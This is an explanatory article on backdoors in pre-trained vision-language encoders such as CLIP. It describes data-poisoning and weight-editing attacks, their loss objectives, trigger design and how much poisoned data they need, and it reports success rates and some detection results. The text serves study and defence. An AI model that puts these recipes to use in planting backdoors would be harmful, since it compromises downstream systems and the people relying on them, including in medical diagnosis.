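# How a backdoor in a pre-trained vision-language encoder affects zero-shot classification, image captioning and feature extraction

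## Shared encoders and what it means to inherit a backdoor

An image encoder is a neural network that turns a picture into a list of numbers representing what the picture shows. Training a good one takes more data and computing power than most organisations have, so they download one trained by someone else and build their own system on top of it. A backdoor in an encoder is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular pattern. The pattern makes the encoder return numbers that represent some other content, and the system built on it can then respond as if the picture showed that content. A system can inherit this fault from the downloaded encoder even if the people who built the system made no mistakes.

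Such encoders are foundation models, large models that a developer trains once on broad data and that others then adapt to many tasks. Developers share them largely because of cost. As *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) explains, a model this expensive has to serve many uses before the expense pays off. Bommasani and colleagues warned early on that all the adapted models downstream inherit the defects of the foundation model, a sentence quoted in *The Cake that is Intelligence and Who Gets to Bake it* (2025). Their report, *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), also calls, more cautiously, for research into how far this sharing might cause uniform failures in the adapted models. The cautious version is the better guide to backdoors, because a defect can reach a system only through the outputs that the system uses, and systems use encoders in quite different ways.

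### Embeddings, and how CLIP learns them

An encoder produces a list of numbers called an embedding, which one can picture as an arrow in a space with hundreds of dimensions. A single number in the list usually means nothing to a person, but the arrow's direction relative to other arrows is meaningful. Two photographs of dogs should give arrows that point in nearly the same direction, and a photograph of a truck should give one that points elsewhere.

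The usual measure of "nearly the same direction" is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two arrows *u* and *v*:

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

The top of the fraction is the sum of the two lists' entry-by-entry products, and the bottom is the product of their lengths as arrows. For (3, 4) and (4, 3), the top is 24 and each length is 5, so the similarity is 24/25, or 0.96. The similarity is 1 for arrows in the same direction, 0 for arrows at right angles, and −1 for opposite arrows.

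Most research on backdoored encoders concerns CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training), which OpenAI released in 2021. CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder that produce embeddings in the same space, so a picture can be compared directly with a sentence. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) describes how OpenAI trained it on 400 million image-caption pairs from the internet. For each batch of N pairs, the training procedure computes the similarity of every image with every caption, which covers N true pairs and N² − N mismatches. It then adjusts the weights of both encoders so that the true pairs score higher and the mismatches lower. In effect, the model learns to pick the right caption for each image from the N in the batch, and the right image for each caption.

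The model learns to link a picture of a stop sign to the words "stop sign" from the captions that people happened to put next to such pictures, not from a fixed list of categories. Controlling a small part of the captions can therefore be enough to do harm.

Some encoders learn from images alone. SimCLR, a popular method of this kind, makes two altered copies of each image, such as by cropping or blurring it, and trains the encoder to give copies of the same image similar embeddings and copies of different images dissimilar ones. An encoder trained this way comes without a text encoder, so a downstream system can do less with it than with CLIP.

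### What a downstream system can read

Xiang, Yang and Jiang (2026), in *Beyond Native Success*, audited how backdoored CLIP checkpoints behave in different uses (a checkpoint is a saved set of model weights that others can download). They start from the observation that a CLIP checkpoint offers three reusable outputs. Two of them are the image embedding, written *f_V(x)* for an image *x*, and the text embedding, *f_T(t)* for a text *t*. The remaining one is the image-text score, which combines them:

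$$s(x,t) = \gamma \, \frac{f_V(x) \cdot f_T(t)}{\|f_V(x)\|\,\|f_T(t)\|}$$

The score is the cosine similarity multiplied by a scaling factor γ, which CLIP learns during training and which OpenAI capped at 100. The factor is the same for every pair, so it changes the margin between captions but not which one scores highest. If an image has a similarity of 0.30 with one caption and 0.25 with another, the scores at the cap are 30 and 25. After the standard conversion to probabilities, the first caption is about 148 times as likely as the second. Without the factor, the ratio would be about 1.05. A small change in an embedding can therefore produce a very confident answer.

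The common uses differ in which output they need:

- In zero-shot classification, the system puts each class name into a sentence such as "a photo of a dog" and gives the image the label whose sentence scores highest.
- In feature extraction, the builder trains a small classifier on labelled examples, with image embeddings as its input.
- In captioning and visual question answering, a language model receives the image encoder's output and writes a description or an answer.
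- In retrieval, the system searches a collection for the images that score best against a written query.
- In ranking, the system puts a given set of candidates in order of their score with a text, and sometimes keeps only the top one.

Feature extraction and captioning use only the image encoder. Zero-shot classification, retrieval and ranking by text use a score that combines the outputs of both encoders. A system can also use the text embedding alone, for example to represent a prompt or a search query. A backdoor confined to one encoder therefore cannot affect a system that uses only the other encoder's embeddings.

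### Backdoors and two things that resemble them

The pattern that activates a backdoor is the trigger, and the class, image or concept for which the model then mistakes the input is the target. Jia, Liu and Gong (2021), in *BadEncoder*, presented what they describe as the first backdoor attack on encoders of this kind. Their trigger was a plain white square in the bottom right corner of the image, and their targets were labels such as "truck" or "priority sign". Any picture with the square in its corner was supposed to come out as a truck, whatever else it showed. (Some backdoors have no target and merely ruin the output on triggered inputs; these are untargeted backdoors.)

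An adversarial example, which is an input crafted to fool a model that nobody has tampered with, can look much like a backdoor attack from outside. In *Targeted Downstream-Agnostic Attack* (2026), the attacker picks a "threat image" and alters other images until a public encoder gives them nearly the same embedding. Classifiers that use the encoder then tend to assign the altered images the class of the threat image, even though the attacker knows neither the classifiers' task nor their data. The method worked across ten ways of pre-training an encoder and three datasets. An attacker can therefore cause a chosen wrong answer in many systems that share an encoder without any backdoor.

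Backdoors and adversarial examples differ in where the weakness comes from. Adversarial examples exploit a property that the encoder acquired in honest training, and the attacker has to compute the alteration with some care. A backdoor is added to the weights, and its trigger can be as crude as a white square because the weights have been altered to respond to it. Replacing the encoder with an untouched copy removes the trigger's planted effect, but it does not stop an adversarial example, which was designed to work on the untouched encoder. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's taxonomy by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), lists evasion, which includes adversarial examples, separately from backdoor poisoning. It also places model poisoning under supply-chain attacks.

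In *Region-Level Black-Box Defense Against Stealthy Embedding-Space Backdoors in CLIP*, Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026) point out that printed words inside a picture can dominate how an ordinary CLIP model interprets it. They also count printed words among the possible backdoor triggers. Some of the effect of such a trigger may therefore be present before anyone plants a backdoor.

A backdoor in an encoder is different from malicious code in a model file. Some file formats for model weights allow a file to run code when a program loads it, and an attacker can use this to take over the computer without changing the model's answers. The kind of backdoor discussed here is stored in the values of the weights, so a scan for executable code will not detect it, and a file format that cannot carry code does not protect against it.

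### Who could plant one, and what lies outside their control

Jia and colleagues consider two possible attackers. One is the original provider, who trains the encoder, plants the backdoor and shares the result with customers or the public. The other is a third party who takes someone else's clean, published encoder, alters the weights and republishes it, for example on GitHub. This third party may never have seen the original training images, but that is only a modest obstacle. When Jia and colleagues used 10,000 photographs of food for the attack, quite unlike the original training images, the backdoor still succeeded on between 84.80% and 98.15% of triggered images, depending on the task.

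Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy describe another attacker, who adds a small number of manipulated image-caption pairs to the training data but never handles the weights and has no access to the model afterwards. They say this could happen with datasets collected from the web, training outsourced to a third party or cloud service, checkpoints fine-tuned by community members, and closed models offered through an online interface.

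Choosing a trustworthy source for an encoder doesn't protect against poisoned training data, though it does protect against the other attackers. Jia and colleagues say that their attack applies only when a customer takes an encoder from an untrusted source. Downloading from the original publisher protects against a republisher, and also against a dishonest provider if the user has judged the provider correctly. It doesn't protect against poisoned data, because the provider is also a victim and distributes the compromised checkpoint in good faith. Judging a provider is often hard, since users often rely on third-party encoders of uncertain provenance, including inside large vision-language models, as Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *BackdoorIDS*. This paragraph describes what an attacker could do and doesn't address how often such attacks have happened.

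None of these attackers controls the victim's own task, data or training. In the threat model of Jia and colleagues, the attacker cannot see the dataset on which the victim trains a classifier or interfere with that training. Xiang and colleagues similarly assume that a provider who modifies weights before release cannot, after deployment, change the victim's pipeline or the pool of candidates from which the victim's system chooses. The builder, by contrast, has full access to the encoder's weights and complete control over any further training, but no control over the pre-training or direct knowledge of it, according to *Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-Trained Encoders* (2026). Even so, Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy describe CLIP as typically frozen in deployment, meaning that builders leave its weights unchanged.

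An attacker has to choose a target in advance and then depend on a victim building a system in which that target exists. A backdoor that turns images into "stop sign" cannot produce that label if the system sorts flowers and has no "stop sign" label. In retrieval and ranking, as Xiang and colleagues observe, a compromised model can promote only a target that is already among the candidates. Someone also has to get the trigger into the input once the system is running.

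### Success rates and the baseline

Experiments on backdoors report a few standard quantities. The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs that produce the attacker's target output. For a classifier and N triggered test images it is

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}[\hat{y}_i = y^*]$$

where *ŷᵢ* is the label that the classifier gives to image *i*, *y\** is the target label, and the bracket counts 1 when the two agree and 0 when they do not. The baseline rate is the same calculation with a clean model: same triggered images, same target, unaltered encoder. Clean accuracy is the share of images without a trigger that the classifier labels correctly. If it is about equal for the clean and the backdoored encoder, a builder's ordinary tests will show nothing amiss.

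The baseline is rarely zero because the test images normally include some from the target class, which a good classifier labels correctly. With ten equally common classes, the expected baseline is about 10%. Xiang and colleagues measured about 9.9% with clean encoders on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, and Jia and colleagues found 10.08% for clean zero-shot CLIP on STL-10, a similar set. On traffic signs, with 43 categories, the figure was 1.96%.

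SVHN, a dataset of house numbers from Google Street View, also has ten classes, one for each digit, but none of the baselines that Jia and colleagues report for it is near 10%.

| Clean encoder | Classifier | Target label | Baseline rate on SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small encoder, pre-trained on CIFAR-10 | trained on SVHN | one | 37.53% |
| Small encoder, pre-trained on STL-10 | trained on SVHN | one | 46.11% |
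| Google's encoder, pre-trained on ImageNet | trained on SVHN | one | 32.28% |
| CLIP | trained on SVHN | one | 20.79% |
| CLIP | zero-shot | zero | 53.55% |

Jia and colleagues attribute the high baseline for "one" to the dataset, in which one is the most common digit. That cannot explain the last row, where the target is "zero". The classifier is a likelier explanation. Clean zero-shot CLIP labels only 11.73% of ordinary SVHN images correctly, barely better than guessing among ten digits, and it labels more than half of the triggered images as zero. This baseline rate is consistent with either the classifier favouring zero with or without the trigger, or the trigger pushing even a clean encoder towards zero.

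With the backdoored encoder, the attack success rate in that last case is 100%, but 53.55% of the triggered images would have been classified as "zero" without any backdoor. The backdoor therefore changed the answer for only the other 46.45%, less than half of what the success rate suggests. Clean accuracy fell only from 11.73% to 11.16%, but this is weak evidence that the attack is well hidden, because there was hardly any accuracy to lose. A classifier this inaccurate is also unlikely to be deployed. The STL-10 experiment is a much better test because the clean zero-shot classifier gets 94.60% of ordinary images right and assigns the target label to only 10.08% of triggered images, so nearly all attack success above about 10% is due to the backdoor.

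## How a trigger is tied to a target inside the encoder

An attacker who wants a white square to turn every picture into a "truck" does not have to touch the classifier that assigns the label. Changing where the encoder places the picture is enough. A backdoored encoder gives an ordinary image almost the same embedding as the clean encoder would, and it gives an image with the trigger an embedding close to the target's. Write *f* for the clean encoder, *f′* for the backdoored one, and *x* ⊕ *e* for the image *x* with the trigger *e* added. The attacker then wants

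$$f'(x) \approx f(x) \quad\text{and}\quad f'(x \oplus e) \approx v^{*}$$

where *v\** is an embedding that represents the target. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *The Platonic Defense*, describe attacks of quite different kinds in this way, from visible patches to changes in an image's frequencies. In all of them the triggered image lands among the embeddings of the target class.

Given an image with the trigger, the encoder outputs an embedding that has the usual number of entries and causes no error, but represents the wrong thing. The next component usually has no other access to the picture, so it cannot recover what the picture showed. A classifier that answers "truck" has worked correctly on the embedding it received. The survey *Backdoor Attacks on Multi-modal Contrastive Learning* (2026) describes the backdoor as changing the arrangement of the representations, not only the boundaries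 that a classifier draws between labels.

How close the triggered image must be to the target depends on how the encoder is used. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy describe a strong version, in which the triggered image matches the target caption far better than the original image matched its own caption. A zero-shot classifier can misclassify the image at a much lower similarity, because the target's sentence only has to outscore the other class sentences for that image.

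*Backdooring CLIP through Concept Confusion* (2025) compared two classifiers built on CLIP, one fine-tuned on clean CIFAR-10 images and the other on a backdoored version of the dataset. It used a method that describes in words what each attention head responds to (an attention head is a small unit that combines information from different parts of the image). The trigger substantially changed these descriptions in the backdoored model but left them largely the same in the clean one. Both models were fine-tuned for a single labelled task, so this is only indirect evidence about backdoors that enter during pre-training.

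### Planting the link through training data

Carlini and Terzis (2021), in *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, showed that an attacker can link a trigger to a target without handling the model. They overlaid a small checkerboard patch on a few hundred unrelated images and paired each image with a caption that mentioned the target. If the target was "basketball", a picture of anything might carry the caption "basketball point guard attempts a dunk against sports team". They took the captions from the training set, and some fitted the target badly, such as one that described a basketball hoop on the side of a rural home. The attack still worked because most of the captions did fit.

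Ordinary CLIP training then links the patch to the target, because it raises the similarity between each image and its caption. The manipulated images share little except the patch, and their captions share little except the target, so linking the patch to the target is an easy way to fit all these pairs at once.

Training can bring an image and a caption together by moving the image's embedding, the caption's, or both. Carlini and Terzis wanted the change to occur in the image encoder, and they argue that varied captions make this likely. With many different captions, the text encoder would have to shift the embedding of each one, whereas the image encoder only has to respond to one patch.

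Xiang and colleagues later combined clean and compromised encoders in all four possible ways and measured how often triggered CIFAR-10 images got the target label.

| Backdoor | Both encoders clean | Only the image encoder compromised | Only the text encoder compromised | Both compromised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned image-caption pairs | 9.91% | 99.99% | 9.94% | 100.00% |
| BadEncoder | 9.88% | 99.98% | 9.88% | 99.98% |

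The BadEncoder result is expected, because that attack alters only the image encoder. The first row is more informative, because poisoned pairs could have changed either encoder, yet the text encoder on its own left the success rate at the baseline. This supports the argument about captions but does not quite settle it for Carlini and Terzis's original experiment, because they trained their models on the poisoned data from the beginning, whereas Xiang and colleagues started from OpenAI's finished weights.

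### How much poisoned data it takes

For their main backdoor experiment, Carlini and Terzis trained an open-source version of CLIP on Conceptual Captions, a set of 3 million captioned web images, with between 150 and 1,500 poisoned examples. They trained 32 models for each setting. With 300 poisoned examples, or 0.01% of the data, the attack succeeded 50% of the time against zero-shot classification. None of the compromised models had a statistically significant loss of zero-shot accuracy.

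The 50% seems to describe the attacker's chance of success across training runs, not the share of triggered images that any one checkpoint mislabels. Carlini and Terzis describe the backdoor experiment as following the same protocol as a companion experiment without a trigger. In that experiment, they tried to make the model mislabel one particular image, with a target drawn from the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a standard image dataset, and defined success as the share of the 32 models that gave the chosen wrong label. A clean model would pick a given label out of 1,000 only about once in a thousand times by chance, so chance explains very little of the result.

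The companion attack needed far fewer poisoned examples, succeeding 40% of the time with three out of 3 million. This makes sense because the model only has to memorise one image, whereas a backdoor has to override the content of any image that carries the patch.

Carlini and Terzis also tested simple classifiers trained on the models' embeddings of 50,000 ImageNet images. In the companion experiment, such a classifier was vulnerable exactly when the zero-shot classifier was. With the backdoor, the zero-shot classifier could be vulnerable when the trained one was not. Carlini and Terzis did not explain the difference, but it is an early sign that a backdoor in an encoder can leave some uses of it unaffected.

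To look at the embeddings directly, they compared pairs of images. Two random clean images had a cosine similarity of about 0.1. Two images with the patch had a similarity of about 0.78 in a model with 0.01% poisoned data, even though the pictures underneath were unrelated. Carlini and Terzis turned this gap into a score:

$$z = \frac{\text{mean similarity of triggered pairs} - \text{mean similarity of clean pairs}}{\text{standard deviation for clean pairs}}$$

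(The formula in their paper divides by the variance, but they describe the gap of 0.68 as five standard deviations.) The score is useful because it varies less between training runs than the success rate does, and they also found that the more similar two embeddings are, the more likely the two images are to get the same label. But it only measures whether the trigger pulls images together. The score could be just as high if all the triggered images gathered in the wrong place, so the evidence that they gather near the target has to come from the classification results.

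Using this score and eight models per setting, Carlini and Terzis found that larger models were easier to compromise. A model with 1 million parameters never acquired the backdoor. At 5 million, the results varied widely, with a score of 5.4 in one run and 0.3 in another. At 30 million, the score was always between 5.1 and 5.9. Even the largest of these models is small by current standards. If the trend holds, today's encoders would be at least as easy to compromise, but that is an extrapolation.

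The number of poisoned examples seems to matter more than their share of the data. With 300 poisoned examples, the backdoor was about equally strong whether the dataset had 50,000 images or 3 million. With 75, its strength stayed about the same up to about a million images but fell at two and three million. *ToxicTextCLIP* (2025), a study of manipulated captions, supports this. It kept the share of poisoned data fixed while enlarging the dataset, and the attack's success rose quickly once there were enough poisoned examples, then levelled off. If only the share mattered, enlarging the dataset should have made little difference.

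This matters a lot for the largest training sets. OpenAI's original CLIP learned from 400 million pairs, and 0.01% of that is 40,000 images, which would take considerable effort to place on the web. A few hundred might be enough if the number needed doesn't grow with the dataset. But the results with 75 examples suggest that dilution eventually weakens a backdoor, and Carlini and Terzis did not test backdoors on datasets larger than 3 million pairs. The number needed at CLIP's scale could be between a few hundred and 40,000, or outside that range.

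A small share of poisoned data can also be easy to detect. *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* (2025) tested eight kinds of backdoor attack using Carlini and Terzis's experimental set-up and found that poisoned examples sit in unusually sparse neighbourhoods of the embedding space, because there are so few of them. Standard outlier detection methods identified them almost perfectly, and filtering Conceptual Captions took less than 15 minutes on four GPUs. This helps whoever trains the encoder, but not a builder who downloads the finished checkpoint without the training data.

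### Altering the weights directly

BadEncoder, the attack by Jia and colleagues, starts from a finished encoder and leaves much less to chance. The attacker picks a picture of the target, called the reference image, and changes the weights until triggered images get nearly the same embedding as that picture. For one trigger *e*, one reference image *r* and a collection *D* of ordinary unlabelled images, the published objective has three terms:

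$$L_0 = -\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D} s\big(f'(x \oplus e),\, f'(r)\big)$$

$$L_1 = -\,s\big(f'(r),\, f(r)\big)$$

$$L_2 = -\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D} s\big(f'(x),\, f(x)\big)$$

Here *s* is a measure of similarity, such as cosine similarity, and the minus signs mean that a higher similarity gives a lower value. The attack minimises a weighted sum of the three. (The full version adds up the first two terms over several pairs of trigger and target, so a single encoder can hold more than one backdoor.)

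The first term pulls the embeddings of triggered images towards the embedding of the reference image. Training with this term alone could move both to a meaningless position, so the second term keeps the reference embedding where the clean encoder puts it. The third term does the same for the embeddings of ordinary images, to preserve clean accuracy.

Jia and colleagues removed one term at a time to test what each contributes. They used a small encoder pre-trained on CIFAR-10 and a classifier trained on STL-10, with "truck" as the target. With the clean encoder, the classifier had an accuracy of 76.14% and a baseline rate of 10.38%.

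| Term removed | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.18% | 99.73% |
| First (triggered images near the reference) | 76.48% | 9.48% |
| Second (reference image stays in place) | 75.85% | 59.15% |
| Third (ordinary images stay in place) | 50.08% | 9.09% |

Without the first term, the encoder has no backdoor, and the attack succeeds about as often as it would on a clean encoder. The attack still works on more than half of the images when only the second term is removed, which suggests that the reference image's embedding drifts but often stays close enough to those of the trucks.

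The last row shows that the attack fails without the third term, even though that term exists to protect clean accuracy. Jia and colleagues explain that the classifier becomes so inaccurate that it mislabels the reference image itself. Triggered images that resemble the reference image then get the same wrong label. A backdoor of this kind therefore depends on the encoder remaining good at its ordinary tasks, which gives the attacker a reason to preserve clean accuracy besides avoiding detection.

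A poor choice of reference image can make the attack fail even with all three loss terms in place. Jia and colleagues tried three pictures of trucks from the internet. The first gave a success rate of 99.73%, but the second gave 11.64% and the third 0.23%, because the classifier did not recognise those two as trucks. Using all three pictures together gave a rate of 99.24%.

The 0.23% success rate is far below the baseline of 10.38%. About a tenth of the test images show trucks, and with the trigger added the classifier failed to recognise nearly all of them. So the backdoor was active, and it presumably moved the images to a part of the feature space that the classifier matched to a different label. A success rate near zero can mean that the attacker missed the intended label, while the system's answers on triggered images are still badly wrong.

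In any attack that works through the encoder alone, the attacker controls where a triggered image lands in the embedding space, but the victim's classifier determines the label for that location. Carlini and Terzis observe that a poisoner in ordinary supervised learning can attach the wrong label directly, whereas in their attack the poisoner can only influence the embedding and hope that the classifier makes the desired mistake.

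### What the trigger can be tied to

An attacker can tie a trigger to a piece of text or a picture, and can match the picture roughly or in detail. This choice largely determines which systems the backdoor can affect.

Poisoned captions tie the trigger to a description. For example, the embedding of a triggered image may move towards sentences about basketball without coming to resemble that of any particular basketball picture. Zero-shot classification compares images with such sentences, so it is directly exposed. A classifier trained on image embeddings doesn't use the sentences, so it goes wrong only if the triggered image also ends up near real photographs of basketball, which closeness to the sentences does not guarantee. This may explain why Carlini and Terzis found trained classifiers that the backdoor did not affect, although they did not test this explanation. Some attacks tie the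 trigger to text more narrowly. One of the two attacks named BadCLIP works only in combination with a specially trained prompt, as Xiang and colleagues confirmed by removing the prompt and the trigger in turn.

BadEncoder trains the image encoder to give any image containing the trigger nearly the same embedding as one reference image. The attack needs no captions, so it also works on encoders trained on images alone. It works against a classifier trained on the embeddings if that classifier assigns the reference image to the target class, and against a zero-shot classifier if the reference image scores highest with the target class's sentence. The attack doesn't change the text encoder, so ordinary images would no longer match their sentences if their embeddings moved. This is one reason the third loss term, which keeps those embeddings in place, matters so much.

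Classifiers use a pooled embedding, a single short list of numbers that summarises the whole picture. Language models that caption images or answer questions usually receive a more detailed grid, with a separate list of numbers for each region of the image. *Stealthy Backdoor Attack in Self-Supervised Learning Vision Encoders* (Liu and Zhang, 2025) gives sizes of about 512 numbers for a typical pooled embedding and more than 40,000 for the detailed features. Many different grids can have nearly the same summary, so an attack that controls the summary may leave the details largely uncontrolled, and a language model that uses those details may not describe the target at all. For this reason, Liu and Zhang's attack, BadVision, aims to reproduce the detailed features of a chosen picture.

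Liu and Zhang also tested whether two poisoning attacks, including that of Carlini and Terzis, could make triggered photographs resemble one chosen target image in two CLIP image encoders. The largest change in average similarity was from 0.232 to 0.265. They explain that poisoning works through the small space that images and captions share (512 numbers in CLIP), which drops the details of the target image, and that a poisoner cannot predict exactly which features the trigger will produce. The backdoor can still be present despite this imprecision, since the same kind of attack can be highly successful at changing a label.

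An untargeted backdoor does not imitate anything. In Liu and Zhang's version, the attacker alters the encoder so that a triggered image gets an embedding as unlike its own clean embedding as possible:

$$\text{minimise}\quad \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D} \cos\big(f'(x \oplus e),\, f'(x)\big)$$

A further loss term keeps the embeddings of clean images close to their original values, as in BadEncoder. The attacker cannot choose the wrong answer, but the attack no longer depends on the victim's system having a label, candidate or concept that corresponds to the target. It can harm any task that depends on what the image shows. Attack success rate does not apply because there is no target output to count, so experiments have to report how far performance falls on triggered images compared with clean ones.

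All of these variants act through the image encoder. An attacker can also tie a text trigger to a target through the text encoder, which exposes systems that depend on a user's written query.

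## Zero-shot classification with a compromised encoder

A zero-shot classifier built on CLIP has no trained parts other than CLIP's two encoders. The builder writes a list of class names, and the classifier picks the one whose text embedding is most similar to the image's embedding. A backdoor in the image encoder can therefore change the label directly.

The text encoder has to process the class sentences only once, because the list stays the same from one picture to the next. For each new picture, the system computes the score *s(x, t)* with every sentence and picks the highest. The softmax function, which converts these scores to probabilities, gives class *i* out of *K* the probability

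$$p(i \mid x) = \frac{e^{s(x,t_i)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{s(x,t_j)}}$$

The trigger is in the picture, so only the image encoder processes it. Using a text encoder from a trusted source doesn't prevent the attack, because the attack relies on the text encoder working correctly. The backdoor makes the image encoder give the triggered picture an embedding close to the one a clean text encoder produces for "a photo of a truck".

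### A worked example

In this example, a classifier with three labels receives a photo of a dog, first without the trigger and then with it. The similarities are invented, and the scaling factor is 100.

| Label | Similarity, no trigger | Probability | Similarity, trigger | Probability | Probability with "truck" off the list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.28 | 99.7% | 0.21 | 0.2% | 73% |
| cat | 0.22 | 0.2% | 0.20 | 0.1% | 27% |
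| truck | 0.20 | below 0.1% | 0.27 | 99.7% | – |

The trigger changes the similarities for "dog" and "truck" by only 0.07 each, but the scaling factor turns this into near certainty about the wrong label. Discarding low-confidence answers therefore wouldn't catch the error. Requiring a minimum similarity wouldn't help much either, since the wrong label's similarity of 0.27 on the triggered image is almost as high as the right label's 0.28 on the clean image.

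If the builder deletes "truck" from the list, the classifier correctly labels the same triggered photo "dog", with a probability of about 73%. But the similarity score for "dog" is now only 0.01 higher than for "cat", down from 0.06 without the trigger, so the classifier could easily label a slightly different photo "cat".

However, the attack can still do harm if the list contains only a label close to the target. Suppose the list has "van" in place of "truck", and the triggered photo has a similarity of 0.25 with the van sentence. "Van" then gets about 98% of the probability. An experiment that counted only "truck" as a success would record this as a failure, even though the system misclassified a dog as a van.

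### BadEncoder on OpenAI's CLIP

Jia and colleagues tested BadEncoder on OpenAI's CLIP in three zero-shot tasks, with one target in each.

| Task | Target | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after | Baseline rate | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects (STL-10) | truck | 94.60% | 92.80% | 10.08% | 99.96% |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | stop sign | 29.83% | 29.84% | 1.96% | 99.82% |
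| House numbers (SVHN) | zero | 11.73% | 11.16% | 53.55% | 100.00% |

The success rates are almost identical, but some matter more than others. The house-number result is weak evidence, for the reason given in the discussion of baselines. On traffic signs, the low baseline shows that the backdoor caused nearly all of the stop-sign answers, but the clean classifier gets seven signs in ten wrong, so hardly anyone would deploy it. Only the object classifier is good enough to use. It also lost the most accuracy, 1.8 percentage points, but a builder would probably not notice the drop without a clean copy of the encoder for comparison.

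The traffic-sign results show that even a classifier that fails on most signs can give the attacker's chosen answer almost every time, as long as it recognises the attacker's reference picture.

### Two attacks named BadCLIP

Two research groups independently gave the name BadCLIP to quite different attacks. In one, Liang, Zhu and colleagues chose "banana" as the target and tuned the trigger before altering the model. They adjusted the pixels of a small patch, covering about 0.5% of the picture, until pictures with the patch had embeddings close to those of banana captions and real photographs of bananas. They then trained OpenAI's CLIP further on captioned images, some of which carried the patch and a banana caption. Because the patch already moved a picture's embedding towards the target, the weights needed to change less, which the group hoped would help the backdoor escape detection and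 survive cleaning.

On the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, the attack succeeded on 98.81% of triggered images. Clean accuracy was 58.60%, compared with 59.69% for the original model. ImageNet is a much better test than the traffic signs or the digits, because an accuracy near 60% with 1,000 labels is far above chance and has plenty of room to fall.

The elaborate tuning added little to zero-shot success. In the same comparison, an ordinary untuned patch succeeded 96.34% of the time, a pattern blended over the whole picture 97.69%, and a patch that Liang and colleagues tuned to the captions alone 98.52%. Some other attacks did much worse. An invisible trigger that differs from picture to picture succeeded only 50.28% of the time, and mmPoison succeeded 0.16% of the time, about what one would expect from a clean model that picks "banana" for one image in a thousand.

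Their comparison omits the usual baseline, the success rate for the clean model. It matters more than usual here because they tuned the patch on the clean encoder to make pictures resemble bananas, so the patch might fool that encoder without any backdoor, as an adversarial example does. Results from Xiang and colleagues, who reproduced the attack on CIFAR-10 and swapped clean and compromised encoders, suggest that this effect is small. With two clean encoders, triggered images got the target label 9.92% of the time. The rate was 99.93% with only the image encoder compromised, so a clean text encoder gave no protection against this attack either. With only the text encoder compromised, it was 9.94%.

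The other *BadCLIP* (Bai, Gao and colleagues, 2023) leaves both encoders unchanged and attacks prompt learning, a popular way to adapt CLIP with few labelled images. Prompt learning replaces the hand-written words around the class name with a few vectors and trains only those vectors. In *BadCLIP*, a small network generates these vectors from each image's embedding. The prompts that represent the classes therefore change from image to image, and a trigger in the image can change them too. The trigger is faint noise over the whole image, which the attacker trains together with the network.

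A builder could be exposed to this attack by using a prompt from a malicious service. Comparing the encoders with the publisher's copy would not reveal the attack, because their weights are unchanged and the text encoder is accurately embedding a malicious prompt. Attack success fell from 100% to 9.98% when Xiang and colleagues removed the prompt, and to 10.02% when they removed the trigger instead.

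Bai and colleagues plotted the embeddings of triggered images from ten random ImageNet classes and found that they still formed separate groups instead of gathering near the target. They also found that a triggered image was most similar to the target's sentence when the prompt was also generated from the triggered image. Much of the attack's effect evidently comes from changes to the text embeddings, which a defender who inspects only image embeddings could miss.

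For their main ImageNet test, Bai and colleagues trained the attack on half of the classes. It succeeded on 99.90% of triggered images from those classes and 99.40% from the other half. They then trained it on ImageNet and applied it unchanged to ten other datasets, including food, pets, aircraft and satellite images, where it succeeded 99.98% of the time on average. Average clean accuracy on the ten datasets was 65.31%, slightly above the 65.02% that CLIP achieves with hand-written prompts. On ImageNet, the malicious prompt raised clean accuracy from 66.74% to 70.77%. A victim who compared the malicious prompt with hand-written ones on ordinary images would therefore have good reason to choose the malicious one.

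### How much the wording and the class list matter

Rewording the prompt shifts every sentence embedding slightly, which changes every score. In the worked example, the truck sentence scored 0.06 higher than the dog sentence on the triggered photo, so a new wording would defeat the backdoor only if it closed that gap.

Published tests give little evidence of how the attack performs when the victim rewords the prompt. Jia and colleagues used one wording per task. They used "A photo of a ..." for objects and digits, and "A traffic sign photo of a ..." for signs because it gave better accuracy. Bai and colleagues tried learned prompts of 4, 8 and 16 vectors on three datasets, and the attack success rate stayed between 99.25% and 99.90%. But the attacker trained those prompts together with the trigger each time, so the result shows only that the attacker can choose the prompt length freely.

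The class list made a large difference in one experiment. Bai and colleagues built a simpler version of their attack that uses the same learned vectors for every picture. Averaged over 11 datasets, it succeeded 95.31% of the time on the classes used in training but only 2.21% of the time on new ones. The version that generates new vectors for each picture succeeded 99.02% of the time on the new classes. The simpler version probably failed on new classes because training had tuned its fixed prompt and the noise to beat one particular set of competing labels.

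A backdoor in the image encoder's weights should depend less on the competing labels, because it moves the image's embedding close to the target label's regardless of the other labels. The ImageNet result of Liang and colleagues fits this, since "banana" competed with 999 other labels. Bai and colleagues found near-perfect transfer, but the target was on the label list in their tests because they took it from the attacker's training classes and kept it when they moved to other datasets. A real food or aircraft classifier might not include that label.

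### Medical image-text models

CLIP-style models for medicine classify scans in the same way, using sentences such as "A histopathology image of ..." followed by the name of a tissue type or disease (histopathology is the study of tissue under a microscope). An attacker who can make such a model misclassify a scan as healthy or diseased could do more harm than one who makes a model misclassify a dog as a truck.

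*Backdoor Attack on Unpaired Medical Image-Text Foundation Models* (Jin, Huang and colleagues, 2024) studied MedCLIP, a model for chest X-rays. Because medical data are scarce, MedCLIP's training matches an X-ray with any text that has the same diagnosis, not only with its own report. This creates more training pairs from the same data, but it also means that one mislabelled X-ray matches many wrong texts. The attack puts a trigger on a few X-rays and changes their labels. It also pushes the embeddings of triggered X-rays away from their original positions.

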